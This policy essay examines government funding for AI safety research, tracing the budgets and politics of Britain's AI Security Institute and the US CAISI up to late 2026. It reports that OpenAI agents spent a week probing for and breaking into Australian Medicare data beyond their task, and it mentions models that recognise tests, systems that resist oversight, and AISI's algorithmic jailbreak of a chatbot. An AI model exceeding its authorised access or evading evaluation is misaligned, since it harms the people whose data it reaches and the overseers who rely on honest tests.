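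Governments are also slow. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best models improve significantly from month to month, while major laws take years. Grants can also fall behind. O'Brien and colleagues published their survey two months after it closed, and by then new models that reason at length before answering had already raised problems it did not cover. A public funder therefore needs some freedom to move money between projects, as DSIT can in Britain.

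Relabelling is harder to prevent. An agency told to support AI safety can rename work it already pays for, and officials can then report an increase without any new research. Outsiders would struggle to spot this at UKRI, for example, which gives no figure for its safety work.

A shared list of research problems, such as the 2026 Singapore Consensus, should help. Its section on preparing society for failures and misuse is new since the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The most urgent items in the 2026 list include:

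- tests that still work when a model recognises that it is in a test;
- safeguards that users cannot easily strip out of models they download;
- tools that help defenders find and repair software flaws before attackers use them;
- ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems.

A funder can ask each applicant which of these problems the project addresses. But the list is broad. It covers screening DNA orders, labelling AI-generated images and reporting incidents, so many existing security programmes could qualify, especially since the 2026 addition. It also doesn't give the cost of any item. Not everyone accepts its boundaries, either. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that the field neglects the effects of AI on jobs.

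A government can better guard against relabelling by giving safety research its own budget line, publishing every grant, and stating what it spent on the same work the year before. Campaigners can ask for these conditions along with the money.

### Crowding out

Crowding out happens when public money replaces private money instead of adding to it. A foundation may stop supporting a laboratory that wins a government grant, but this is not necessarily a loss for AI safety, because the foundation can spend that money on another project in the field. Public money adds nothing to the field only if the foundation moves its money to an unrelated cause, or if a company cuts its own safety budget by as much as the grant.

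There is little direct evidence on how often public funding crowds out other AI safety work, so the risk has to be judged from the kind of work being funded. Foundations cannot easily replace a government team with access to secret intelligence. They also cannot offer researchers independence from AI wealth when much of their own money comes from it. Crowding out is more likely when a public agency funds the same non-profit groups as the foundations, for similar projects. It can also happen when a new institute fills its posts with people who were already doing safety research elsewhere.

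Countries can also crowd each other out. Britain provides most of the public funding for which budgets are known, and other governments can use its published results for free. A Treasury official might ask why British taxpayers should pay for knowledge that mainly helps American companies. Blomquist and colleagues answer with the economist Mancur Olson's observation that some members of a group gain enough from a public good to pay for it alone. For a country with a large economy to protect, a few tens of millions of pounds a year could be worthwhile even if nobody else contributed, though other governments could use the same reasoning to justify not contributing.

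### Research instead of regulation

Some of the people most worried about AI distrust research budgets, because a government can announce one and put off harder decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves the public exposed. A minister can cite the risk of acting too early to justify delaying rules for years.

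The objection is strongest where the science is already good enough. The 2026 Singapore Consensus described research on images of child sexual abuse as comparatively mature, and identified standards and adoption as the main obstacles. It added that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More research would do little for such problems unless companies also had stronger reasons to use what researchers have found.

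In other cases, regulation depends on research. A law cannot sensibly forbid the release of models that help people make biological weapons if nobody can measure how much a model helps. Research can also complement a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for using the time gained from slower development to study safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines the trade-off in an economic model where computing power for safety can be diverted from customers or from research on more powerful AI. If safety research makes most of its progress without dedicated computing power, slowing research on more powerful AI gives safety research more time, while extra computing power helps it relatively little. In that case, it would be a mistake for campaigners to drop demands for a slowdown in return for a computing grant.

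### Arguments for officials

In meetings, campaigners usually choose an argument that suits the listener rather than set out four premises. Experiments have compared how well such arguments persuade, but where the money goes also tends to depend on which argument is used.

**Independent expertise.** Officials cannot oversee an industry they do not understand. AI companies know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how their unreleased models perform, but they disclose only some of it. Outsiders cannot find out by repeating the work because it is too expensive. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and could pass $1 billion by 2027. This argument supports funding a government institute with its own staff and computers, such as AISI, but gives little reason to fund university researchers. The institute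 would also need access to the models, which funding alone may not secure.

The national security argument is that AI could make hacking and building biological weapons easier. Defence and intelligence officials already think about both threats, so they need less persuading. Money won with this argument tends to go to security agencies and to tests for dangerous abilities, which experts in the 2025 survey ranked near the top. But results kept secret cannot help other researchers, and much of the money may go to general defences, as most of Britain's 2026 security package did.

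Some argue that public funding would help a country compete with China, because safe models would help it lead in AI and set the world's standards. This argument appeals to politicians who dislike regulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the premise that safety research is a public good, since rivals can use a public good too. Blomquist and colleagues warn that governments acting alone may intensify the race. Chinese and Western scientists have tried to present safety as a common interest. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels describes a meeting in Venice where researchers from both sides, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, came together. A budget designed to beat China is more likely to pay for standards and faster development than for such exchanges.

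Ministers like the argument that safety research builds trust in AI and so encourages adoption, because it makes safety part of economic growth. In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption". A foreword to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) made a stronger prediction of "no adoption of this technology without safety". Taken literally, that was wrong, because by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week despite many unsolved safety problems. The argument is more convincing when applied to businesses, which hesitate to give AI agents access to their accounts and customer data. It leads to spending on reliability, standards and certification, which is the research companies have most reason to fund themselves,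 since they can sell more when their products are reliable.

**Extinction.** A small chance of killing everyone can justify a large budget, as Jones's calculation shows. Campaigners sometimes add the value of all the people who might live in the future, but Shulman and Thornley advise against relying on this with democratic governments because, taken seriously, it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments use for road safety already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The extinction argument most directly supports research on alignment and on controlling AI systems that resist oversight, which has the least commercial appeal. An official who believes the argument may also ask why the government should let companies build such systems at all, and a research grant is only a partial answer.

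## Britain's AI Security Institute, from £100 million in 2023 to the 2026 Budget

The British government has used several of these arguments, one after another, to justify the same institution. When it gave £100 million to an AI taskforce in April 2023, ministers talked mainly about economic growth. By June they were talking about extreme risks, and since 2025 they have presented AISI, which grew out of the taskforce, as part of national security. AISI now works under its third prime minister, and in October 2026 the Treasury promised it another £120 million.

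### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. On 13 March 2023, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy, the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Two days later the Budget set aside about £900 million for a supercomputer and other computing power for AI. The first famous open letter came a week after the Budget, on 22 March, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

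On 13 April the Financial Times published an essay by Ian Hogarth (2023), *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, and what he had seen worried him. He argued that the race between companies could, at worst, destroy humanity or make it obsolete. The essay went viral, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*.

Eleven days later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave the taskforce its first £100 million. In the UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they promised to spend it on AI infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Most of the announcement concerned growth, productivity and "sovereign" British capability. Donelan said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability so that people and businesses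 would trust AI enough to use it. In a forum post the next day, *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) concluded that the main motive was faster economic growth.

Sunak's emphasis changed in May, when he invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting, based on accounts from two people familiar with it. After a polite discussion of the opportunities for Britain, Sunak surprised his guests by asking about the risks and why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also persuaded each of them to let government testers examine their newest models before release.

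The dates in this account do not quite fit. TIME places the meeting about three weeks before a speech on 12 June, but the declaration's organisers did not publish it until 30 May. Sunak may have known about it in advance, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations.

In either case, the declaration, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, had a large effect. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" by early June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety during a trip to Washington that month. On 12 June he told a London technology conference that the pioneers of AI were warning of extreme risks, and that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety".

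On 18 June the government put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a "key focus" of the coming months and did not mention the public-service pilots. The taskforce's funding was still £100 million. In September ministers told Parliament that they had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in late October Sunak announced that Britain would have an AI Safety Institute.

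The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks, and Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems. Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that Sunak gave few details.

### Who had access to Sunak

Three advisers did much of the work. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the investment company Entrepreneur First and chair of ARIA, advised Sunak on the taskforce from April and then helped prepare the summit as one of his two representatives. In early June, The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported Clifford's view that nobody yet knew how to control AI models. Hogarth chaired the taskforce and reported directly to the prime minister. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024, led the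 government's work on the summit and on setting up AISI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. The heads of the three leading AI companies also had access to Sunak, as the May meeting showed.

Critics thought this circle was too small and too close to the industry. In *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), the campaign group The Citizens pointed out that investors in Clifford's company included Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. It also asked how a researcher with links to OpenAI and effective altruism had come to join the taskforce. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and its supporters have long funded work on AI risk.

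The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that the government had meanwhile dismissed a board of eight advisers who had once seemed likely to scrutinise how public bodies used algorithms. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill acknowledged complaints about the summit's "narrow cast list" and focus on doom, but credited Sunak with trying to lead.

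The critics were right about who had access to Sunak, but it is harder to show that these people shaped policy to suit the AI companies. Hogarth had called for the AI race to slow down, which would have hurt many of his own investments, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. Unequal access more clearly affected which risks received attention. People worried about biased algorithms in welfare offices had less access to Sunak than people worried about bioweapons, and in 2025 the institute stopped working on bias altogether.

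### Did campaigners win the £100 million?

The pause letter and Hogarth's essay probably didn't prompt the £100 million. The government had announced the taskforce before either was published, and the eleven days between the essay and the funding announcement were too few to plan, cost and approve a new programme. The aims also differed, since the letter asked companies to pause and the government promised to help Britain adopt AI faster. Someone may have argued for safety research in private before March, but if so, little of that argument appeared in the April announcement.

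Campaigners can more plausibly claim credit for the change of purpose between April and June. There is strong evidence of their influence: Sunak publicly cited the warnings of AI's pioneers, and the government hired the author of the most prominent British essay on the subject. In October 2023 James Phillips wrote in The Spectator that concern over the speed of progress was behind the decision to set up the taskforce. That account fits what the taskforce had become by then, but not the plan Donelan described in April.

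The change had other causes too. Britain could not match American companies' spending on AI, but it could be first to test their models, and a summit gave Sunak a chance to lead an international effort. The heads of the companies also took part willingly, which made the policy easier to introduce. Even so, Sunak quoted their warnings and those of the scientists, and it is hard to see why he would have turned from AI adoption to extreme risks without them.

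Campaigners had an advantage because the £100 million was new and largely unspent, and its taskforce answered to the prime minister, who could redirect the money without asking the Treasury for more. Persuading a minister to repurpose an approved budget may be much easier than persuading one to create a new budget.

### Building a testing institute

Officials wanted AISI because they thought democratic governments could not influence decisions about AI unless they could examine it themselves. That required access to the models, but the companies' promise of "early or priority access" was vague. TIME reports that the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The companies refused, because anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model. Officials dropped the request when it became clear they could run most of their tests through a chat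 interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

Testers worried that a company watching its own servers could learn which questions AISI asked and train the model to pass, so the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests. AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models. Instead of asking about a dangerous virus, its testers could ask about a harmless one that required similar laboratory skills. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, explained that a model able to help with the harmless virus could help with the dangerous one.

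By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, and had recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had also released a free tool that companies and other governments used for their own tests. But it often didn't publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them, and it had no legal power to make them act. Irving said that tests could find dangers but not rule them out, and that greater confidence would need "a lot more resources".

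Only a small part of the money went to outside researchers. In May 2024 Donelan announced grants of up to £8.5 million (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*, 2024). They covered "systemic AI safety", meaning how hospitals, power networks and other parts of society can cope with AI, including deepfakes and cyber attacks. The programme also invited proposals on using AI to raise productivity, so not all of it was safety research.

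### Surviving a change of government

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election. AISI was closely associated with him, and the new Labour government could have closed it. De Zoete left, but Hogarth stayed as chair. Clifford, who had helped build the taskforce, went on to advise the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI (New Statesman, 2026).

Labour also had a use for the institute. It had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and AISI was working on thresholds that a government could use to decide when a model was dangerous enough to regulate. The rules did not appear, perhaps partly because ministers wanted the same companies to invest in Britain. AISI suited that aim too, because its agreements with the companies were voluntary. It had few opponents because it satisfied people who wanted regulation without imposing any.

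The bigger change came on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said he had not come to talk about AI safety. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) presented the new name as a retreat from safety and linked it to an agreement, announced the same day, for Anthropic to help the government use AI in public services.

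In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech by the AI Security Institute (AISI). This was a real loss, since Sunak had promised in 2023, according to James Heale of The Spectator, that the institute would study "all the risks", including bias and misinformation. But AISI kept testing whether AI could help people carry out chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. One of that team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

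Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. Alignment research also continued, and AISI later led the Alignment Project. The new name mostly affected who would support or oppose the institute. A Home Office minister or a defence scientist now had a reason to want it funded, and the institute no longer sounded like something an American administration hostile to "AI safety" should oppose.

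### How much money AISI has

Published figures for AISI's budget vary because they cover different periods.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £100 million | Start-up money for the taskforce, announced in April 2023 with no stated period |
| £66 million | AISI's budget for 2025/26 |
| £240 million | The four years from 2026/27, at £60 million a year |
| £120 million | The addition announced in October 2026, with no stated period |

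The £240 million came from the spending review of June 2025. The total is more than double the original £100 million, but it comes to £60 million a year for four years, 9% less than the £66 million DSIT had budgeted for 2025/26. The annual amount doesn't rise with inflation, so if prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy what £56.5 million buys in the first year. Civil Service World reported that the same settlement included up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, a fairly clear sign that Labour gave them higher priority than the institute in 2025.

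The £120 million raises planned spending over the four years from £240 million to £360 million, if AISI spends all of it by March 2030. The yearly budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million if the money were spread over the last three of those years, or to £90 million if it were spread over all four. The Treasury gave no period for AISI's money, though the same announcement gave three years for its money for research on AI and the economy, so the £120 million can't be read as a yearly increase.

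### The Budget of October 2026

Starmer had left office by then. Andy Burnham's government took over in July 2026, and the new chancellor, John Healey, soon chose 28 October for his first Budget, earlier than many analysts expected, according to Dunton (2026), in *Healey sets October date for Autumn Budget*. Healey announced most of the AI measures four days ahead of it, as a package of more than £600 million. The items that HM Treasury listed add up to £621 million:

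| Purpose | Main items | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and studying AI models | AISI | £120 million | 19% |
| Biosecurity | AI Biosecurity Lab, disease surveillance, medical countermeasures | £165 million | 27% |
| Cyber defence | National Cyber Shield, centre for finding software flaws | £130 million | 21% |
| British AI industry | Investment fund, government purchasing, chip design academy | £138 million | 22% |
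| Adoption and economic effects | Local partnerships, prize for useful AI, AI Economics Institute | £68 million | 11% |

Even the £120 million covers routine testing and writing technical standards as well as research. A little safety work may appear under other headings. For example, the government's purchasing scheme covers AI security and assurance (independent checks on AI products) as well as tools for hospitals.

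techUK counts more than £700 million. Its list adds a £60 million fund for AI in government, called the Pathfinder Fund, and gives the purchasing scheme £80 million instead of £60 million. Those two changes raise the total to £701 million. The larger purchasing figure fits the Budget text, which gave the Sovereign AI Unit £140 million in all, according to Professional Security (2026).

The same text included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which was not in the earlier announcement. The unit is to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, go out of control. Outside AISI, this is the Budget item closest to safety research. The unit could find out why an agent broke its limits, but some of the money will presumably pay for emergency response.

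The biosecurity lab shows how easily headlines inflate such sums. Paul's *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics* combines two contributions in its headline figure. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits cost the companies less to supply than their listed price.

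### Why AISI got more money

The security incidents of that autumn are the most obvious explanation. In June 2026, during a research task, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that published statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files, though investigators found that patients' confidential data was safe. OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the break-in public on 24 September.

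OpenAI's agents had spent almost a week trying different ways to obtain Australian health data, according to activity records reported by ABC News and summarised in ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and apologised to Australia for the break-in and the delay. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October speech that a comparable attack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who objected that the speech contained no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

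The PHP flaws that led governments to shut down websites in October were a different kind of event, because the AI did what its makers wanted but found flaws faster than website owners could cope with. Researchers used OpenAI's technology to find them, and 32 British government services went offline for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* found no reports that attackers had exploited the flaws by then.

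The PHP shutdown came too late to shape the package, but the Australian case became public 30 days before the announcement. A month is long enough to add money for an existing institute or invent a small new unit, but probably too short to design a biosecurity lab and negotiate credits and research support with four companies. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the government first announced the cyber shield in May, so the shield certainly came before the Australian case became public.

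The £40 million unit is the item that best fits the Australian incident. Its purpose is to investigate agents that escape control, which is almost exactly what had happened in the case of the Medicare site. If the incident influenced any funding, it was probably this item, and the money did not go to AISI by name.

A dispute with Washington may also have helped AISI's case. In September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to show their latest models to British testers until American laboratories had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Britain then negotiated to keep its early access. A minister could conclude that more money might make AISI a partner the Americans did not want to lose, or that it might pay for staff who had nothing to test.

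#### The request from industry

techUK made its submission in September, before the Treasury's deadline on the 9th and so before the Australian case became public. Besides the AISI funding, it asked for more money for the purchasing scheme, and the Budget provided both. It also asked for help with the cost of adopting AI for smaller firms, and for a tax credit for investment in open-source AI, whose code or models anyone can use. It cited an estimate that the credit would raise yearly investment from £694 million to £871 million. Healey gave neither.

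So techUK got what it asked for when it wanted more money for something the government already ran, but not when it wanted a new tax break or subsidy. We would expect this if the Treasury followed its own priorities and some of techUK's requests happened to match them. The submission may still have helped officials who wanted the money by letting them show that industry supported the funding. Companies have good reason to like AISI, because it gives their customers some confidence in AI without costing the companies anything.

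#### Public concern

Healey presented the package as a response to "the concerns of working people", and Narayan promised that the government would not let "tech barons" do as they pleased. Public worry about AI probably made it easier to fund the package. But the concern Healey addressed most directly was job losses, which he answered with a different measure, £10 million a year to study how AI will change work and industry. Other critics wanted AI development to slow down, which more testing does not achieve. Public concern therefore better explains why there was an AI package than why AISI received the share it did.

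#### AISI's own record

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release, because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA, a think tank. Within a week AISI publicly warned that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

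The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The security minister cited AISI's work on Mythos in a speech published by the UK government (2026). In May, a New York Times profile, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), called AISI a model for other countries. The profile opens with four AISI experts trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When direct questions failed, they used an algorithm that AISI had written for the purpose.

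By July AISI had over 100 technical staff, and DSIT, the ministry that runs it, described it as the world's leading government capability in its field. The opposition agreed, so a chancellor could give AISI money without a fight in Parliament. When the package appeared, the Conservatives' AI spokesman, Ben Spencer, complained about burdens on business but wanted AISI to keep its "world-leading position".

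AISI's good record cannot fully explain the increase, because in October 2025 it already had a strong reputation and access to the leading companies' models, yet DSIT planned to hold its funding at £60 million a year until 2030. Between then and the next Budget, AI hacking went from a risk AISI tested for to a problem governments had to deal with, first with Mythos and then with agents that broke into real websites. That gave the Treasury a reason to spend more on AI security, and AISI was the obvious place to put some of the money because it had examined the most dangerous models before almost anyone else in government.

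This explanation fits the dates better than the others, and it does not require the AI agent's hack of Australia's Medicare to have been decisive, since Mythos had already demonstrated the risk in April. The best evidence for or against it would be DSIT's bid to the Treasury. If DSIT asked for the £120 million before 24 September, the hack at most made an existing request easier to grant, and AISI's supporters in Whitehall did more to secure the funding than the hack did.

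## The US testing centre that stayed at $10 million a year

The Biden administration announced an American counterpart to AISI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Congress let it spend up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 and kept the figure the same in 2025 and 2026. It did so even though senators from both parties, more than 80 organisations, several leading AI companies and finally President Trump's science adviser supported funding for the centre's work in those years. This public coalition was broader than any that AISI had in Britain.

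The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

### Four requests and what Congress allowed

| Fiscal year | Request | Allowed for the centre |
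|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Four senators ask for $10 million to set it up (January 2024) | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | More than 80 organisations back $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work (April 2024) | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 | 24 organisations repeat the $47.7 million request (May 2025) | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | 26 organisations ask for an increase but name no sum (April 2026) | Not settled by early December 2026 |

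The first request succeeded. On 5 January 2024, two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, wrote to the leaders of the Senate subcommittee that funds NIST. They explained that NIST would use $10 million to hire specialists in testing models for weaknesses and dangerous abilities, start a joint research centre on testing methods, and support a consortium to bring the results into industry (Office of Senator Young, 2024).

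Congress included the $10 million in the spending law it passed that March. The senators had asked for that amount for the same purpose two months earlier, and the appropriators had good reason to listen because Cantwell chaired the committee that writes policy for NIST. This is strong evidence that the letter helped. But the senators seem to have taken their plan from NIST, and the administration that had just created the institute presumably wanted the money too.

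The success was smaller than it looked, because the law set a maximum for the institute's funding but no minimum. NIST "may use up to" $10 million a year on the institute, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) put it. In the same law, Congress cut NIST's total budget by more than 10%.

On 23 April 2024 a much larger group asked for more, backing NIST's own request for an extra $47.7 million in fiscal year 2025 for AI research, standards and testing. Signatories of the letter, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, but also the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with extinction risk. The money was for NIST, which would have decided how much of it reached the institute.

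Congress then failed to pass ordinary spending bills for 2025. In March 2025 it extended the previous year's arrangements to the end of September, including the institute's $10 million and the cut to NIST. The coalition's request failed without anyone in Congress having to reject it. It might have failed in a normal year too, but a full-year stopgap made success almost impossible.

The coalition repeated the $47.7 million figure in May 2025, for fiscal year 2026. The figure came from a Biden administration budget request that was by then more than a year old. Trump's first budget outline gave NIST a single line and did not mention its work on AI. The signers were now asking for money the new administration had not requested, whereas in 2024 they could tell appropriators that they were supporting the agency's own request.

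The $55 million in the 2026 law covers all of NIST's AI work, including CAISI's $10 million. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the agreement as a boost for AI research. However, the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ refers to NIST's "ongoing" efforts, so at least part of the $55 million pays for work that NIST was already doing.

CAISI also received a loan in 2026, in addition to its appropriation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the loan was for $10 million, spread over two years, and came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. That brings CAISI's funding for the year to about $15 million. Published comparisons with Britain differ because only some include the loan. Transformer includes it and puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press counts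 only the appropriation and puts the ratio at about eight to one.

In its April 2026 letter, the coalition asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding but did not say by how much. A request with no figure is harder for a sympathetic member to pass on to the subcommittee.

### How the wording changed

The coalition reused whole paragraphs of its 2024 letter in its 2025 and 2026 letters, with some changes. In 2024 the signers wanted NIST to have money to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI". In 2025 they left out "regulate" and replaced a phrase about responsible development with one about preventing misuse by people who threaten public safety and national security. The third letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), put competitiveness and the administration's AI Action Plan first.

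The emphasis changed, but all three letters contain the same sentence about safeguarding the public from harm, and all three end with American technological leadership. Even the four senators, whose main subject was safety, called the institute a way for the United States to keep its lead in AI innovation.

The shift began before Trump's election. On 21 October 2024, two weeks before the vote, more than 60 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to authorize the institute by the end of the year. In their letter, published by the trade association SIIA (2024), they stressed innovation, leadership and national security, and warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules for AI.

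They had a bill to support, which the House Science Committee had approved on 11 September with endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Its stated purpose was American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. Congress did not enact it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led that bill, introduced another in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has almost the same statement of purpose, but without the words "robustness, resilience, and safety".

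The administration's sharpest change was in language. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name CAISI on 3 June 2025, less than three weeks after the coalition's second letter. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI's new tasks included checking foreign models for hidden weaknesses and malicious behaviour, and it was to keep testing whether AI could help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Obernolte later said that the old institute and the new centre had "many of the same functions".

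None of the five letters mentions China. Congress and the administration brought China into the argument themselves. In the 2026 spending agreement, Congress told NIST to compare American and Chinese AI capabilities. CAISI had already published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The new wording probably helped CAISI survive. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order within a week of taking office, and an institute with "safety" in its name and a Biden-era mission was an obvious candidate for closure. Republicans could defend a centre that tested Chinese models. But CAISI also cost little and had no power over companies, and several companies wanted it to continue, so it may not have needed much defending. The coalition's role is less clear, because in its second letter it still used the old name and asked for the old sum.

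Congress asked CAISI for comparisons with China but kept the limit at $10 million a year, so CAISI had more to do with the same money. A politician who values CAISI for tracking Chinese models can be satisfied with a few good reports a year, which a small team can produce. CAISI would need a much larger team to test every major American model before release and develop better ways to do it.

### Who controls CAISI

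At a hearing in January 2026, Obernolte said he planned to introduce a bill to establish CAISI in law, so that each new administration would not create its own agency. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that this was important. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Kratsios wanted CAISI to concentrate on technical standards, which he saw as NIST's strength. Writing standards takes far fewer computers and specialists than testing does.

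In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then dropped him after four days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that the White House had learned that Burns used to work for Anthropic, with which it was on bad terms. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. The department appointed Chris Fall instead.

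At about the same time, Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly with the department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The following month, the department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, but the order does not require them to or authorize any compulsory licence (Mondaq's *AI* (2026)). Trump gave the job of designing classified tests of hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, but not to CAISI, which had been testing models since the Biden administration.

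A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should learn.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a part in testing, but argued that CAISI's public reports helped American researchers and had alerted businesses to security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd was using an argument about China to defend open publication, which safety researchers also wanted.

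CAISI had little influence on the year's most important decisions about AI models. The administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving its release. CAISI tested the Anthropic models, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer is an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, which supports many of the groups that want a stronger CAISI, but its account fits the other reports.

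Fall resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). NIST's director became acting head. By November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had not resumed publishing. Some of its staff were reporting informally to the White House.

### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

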